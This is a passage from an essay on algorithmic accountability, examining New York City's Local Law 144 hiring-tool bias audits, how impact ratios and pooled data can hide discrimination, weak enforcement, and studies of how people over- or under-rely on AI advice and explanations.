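Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to a hospital's records. Few deployers will give outsiders that much access, so only audits required by law can replace explanations. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, the first law in the world to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

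The law covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

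The audit centres on one number:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with that law but may still face a discrimination claim.

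Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 audits in the first six months. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year, until November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often involves some automation.

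The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An employer whose recruiters officially give the software's score and the interview equal weight can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it.

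The published audits are also hard to learn from. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8, but 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.84. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 42 ÷ 120 = 0.35 and their ratio 0.70. If all 20 were women it advanced, their ratio would be 1.03.

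Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that disclosed the number of missing applicants. On the worst assumption, that the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

Some audits contain almost no information about the employer that posts them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and use invented "test data" if there are too few real cases. One auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit could not show how the tool treats anyone.

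Pooling can also hide discrimination inside an average. Suppose a tool screens 200 white and 200 Black applicants, half of each for warehouse jobs and half for office jobs:

| Job | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio for the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Office | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

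The combined figure is perfect, but each job fails the 0.8 test on its own. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they read. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't settle whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

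The city did little to enforce the law at first. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the agency had found one problem in 32 companies' audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

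The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still discussed the law under the heading "Enforcement Gaps".

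These are problems with Local Law 144 more than with audits as such. A stricter law could fix many of them, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a longer list of protected groups. Explanation duties have gone unenforced too, as Uber's drivers discovered. But a driver who gets no explanation knows it and can go to court, while a job applicant can't tell that an audit used random numbers and depends on an official to notice.

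### Accurate models and the people who oversee them

Even a careful audit of a model may measure the wrong thing, because a person often decides what to do with the model's output. An accurate diagnosis does not help the patient if the doctor ignores it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies to London partly on these grounds, arguing that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes.

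Buijsman uses this to argue that even people who care only about outcomes should want explanations, because an accurate model can leave decisions no better, or make them worse, when people have to oversee it.

People sometimes trust the model too little. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw the verdict of a system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their minds. Buijsman reports that they were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. (Stubbornness explains why they didn't improve. It doesn't explain a decline, which is small enough to be chance.)

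People can also trust an AI system too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time and effort on the task, and did worse, than those whose system was 75% accurate. A buyer who compared only the two accuracy figures would have chosen the system that led to worse assessments.

These results are a good reason to audit final decisions as well as models. They don't yet show that explanations would help, and Buijsman admits that most experiments have been discouraging. He cites four studies from 2020 to 2023 in which people saw counterfactuals or the importance of each input, and relied on the system no more wisely than before. Participants in such studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do next. He infers that these methods didn't help anyone understand the system,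 so the experiments provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve.

That is a weak defence of current law, even if it is true. Today, deployers can send people counterfactuals and lists of important inputs. If these don't improve a loan officer's judgement, a legislator has little reason to rely on the hope that better explanations would.

The more encouraging trials used explanations designed to make the system's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that such explanations reduced over-reliance and improved performance, and de Jong and colleagues found the same in 2025 with partial explanations, which leave some of the work to people. In a 2024 study by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying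 on it just as much when it became less accurate, so their results suffered.

A reader can often check whether an explained solution to a puzzle works, but a loan officer can't check an estimated 84% chance of repayment the same way. If the explanation includes a missed payment, the officer can check whether it happened and ask whether there was a good excuse, but can't check how much it should count. Explanations should therefore help officers catch wrong or misleading entries in a file, but help much less when the model weighs accurate entries badly.

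All these trials tested explanations given to the person deciding or doing the task, not to the person affected, so they support a duty to inform loan officers more than a right for applicants. Buijsman makes a separate argument that applies to applicants, which is that people who can challenge the reasoning behind a decision help to correct mistakes, and over the years this makes outcomes better than the model's initial accuracy would suggest. This is plausible, but as Robodebt showed, the institution has to be willing to learn from the challenges it loses.

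He advises against asking people to approve or overrule a machine's decision. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee examines each of the others without AI assistance and pays many of them, so every rejected claimant can get an explanation from the person who rejected the claim. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and either could send the patient for more tests. This method detected more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and took less work.

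The toy bank could copy the insurer. Its network would approve everyone with an estimate of 90% or more, and a loan officer who hadn't seen the estimate would decide the remaining applications. This would give refused applicants most of what they want. But it would take up a lot of the officers' time, and applicants would again depend on people who may not know what influenced their decisions. The officer would also still know that the network hadn't approved the applicant, which is a hint about the estimate.

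Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system improves final decisions despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. He and London agree more here than they seem to, since London also asks for trials that measure what happens to patients, and such trials would include cases where doctors ignored the system or followed it blindly.

### One person in an audit

Suppose the toy bank commissions a careful audit, which finds that 40 of its last 1,000 refusals were mistakes. Each refused applicant then knows that there is a 4% chance, the same for everyone, that the bank was wrong about them. The applicant whose payment failed because of a problem with someone else's computers is one of the 40, but they can't learn this from the audit or find anything in it to use in an appeal. The audit also doesn't show applicants what they would need to change to qualify next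 year.

An audit also compares only the groups that its designers thought of. Local Law 144 requires figures for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for disability. An employer could have published ratios showing no disparity by sex, race or ethnicity for the personality test that kept Kyle Behm out of work, and those ratios would not have shown how the test treated people with bipolar disorder.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes using counterfactual reasoning about each decision to look for bias in software that screens job applications, and treats the result as evidence for a human reviewer. If an auditor finds this way that a rejected woman would have got an interview as a man, that finding is a counterfactual explanation of her rejection. She could use it to contest the decision, but Local Law 144 would not entitle her to see it, because employers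 have to publish only a summary.
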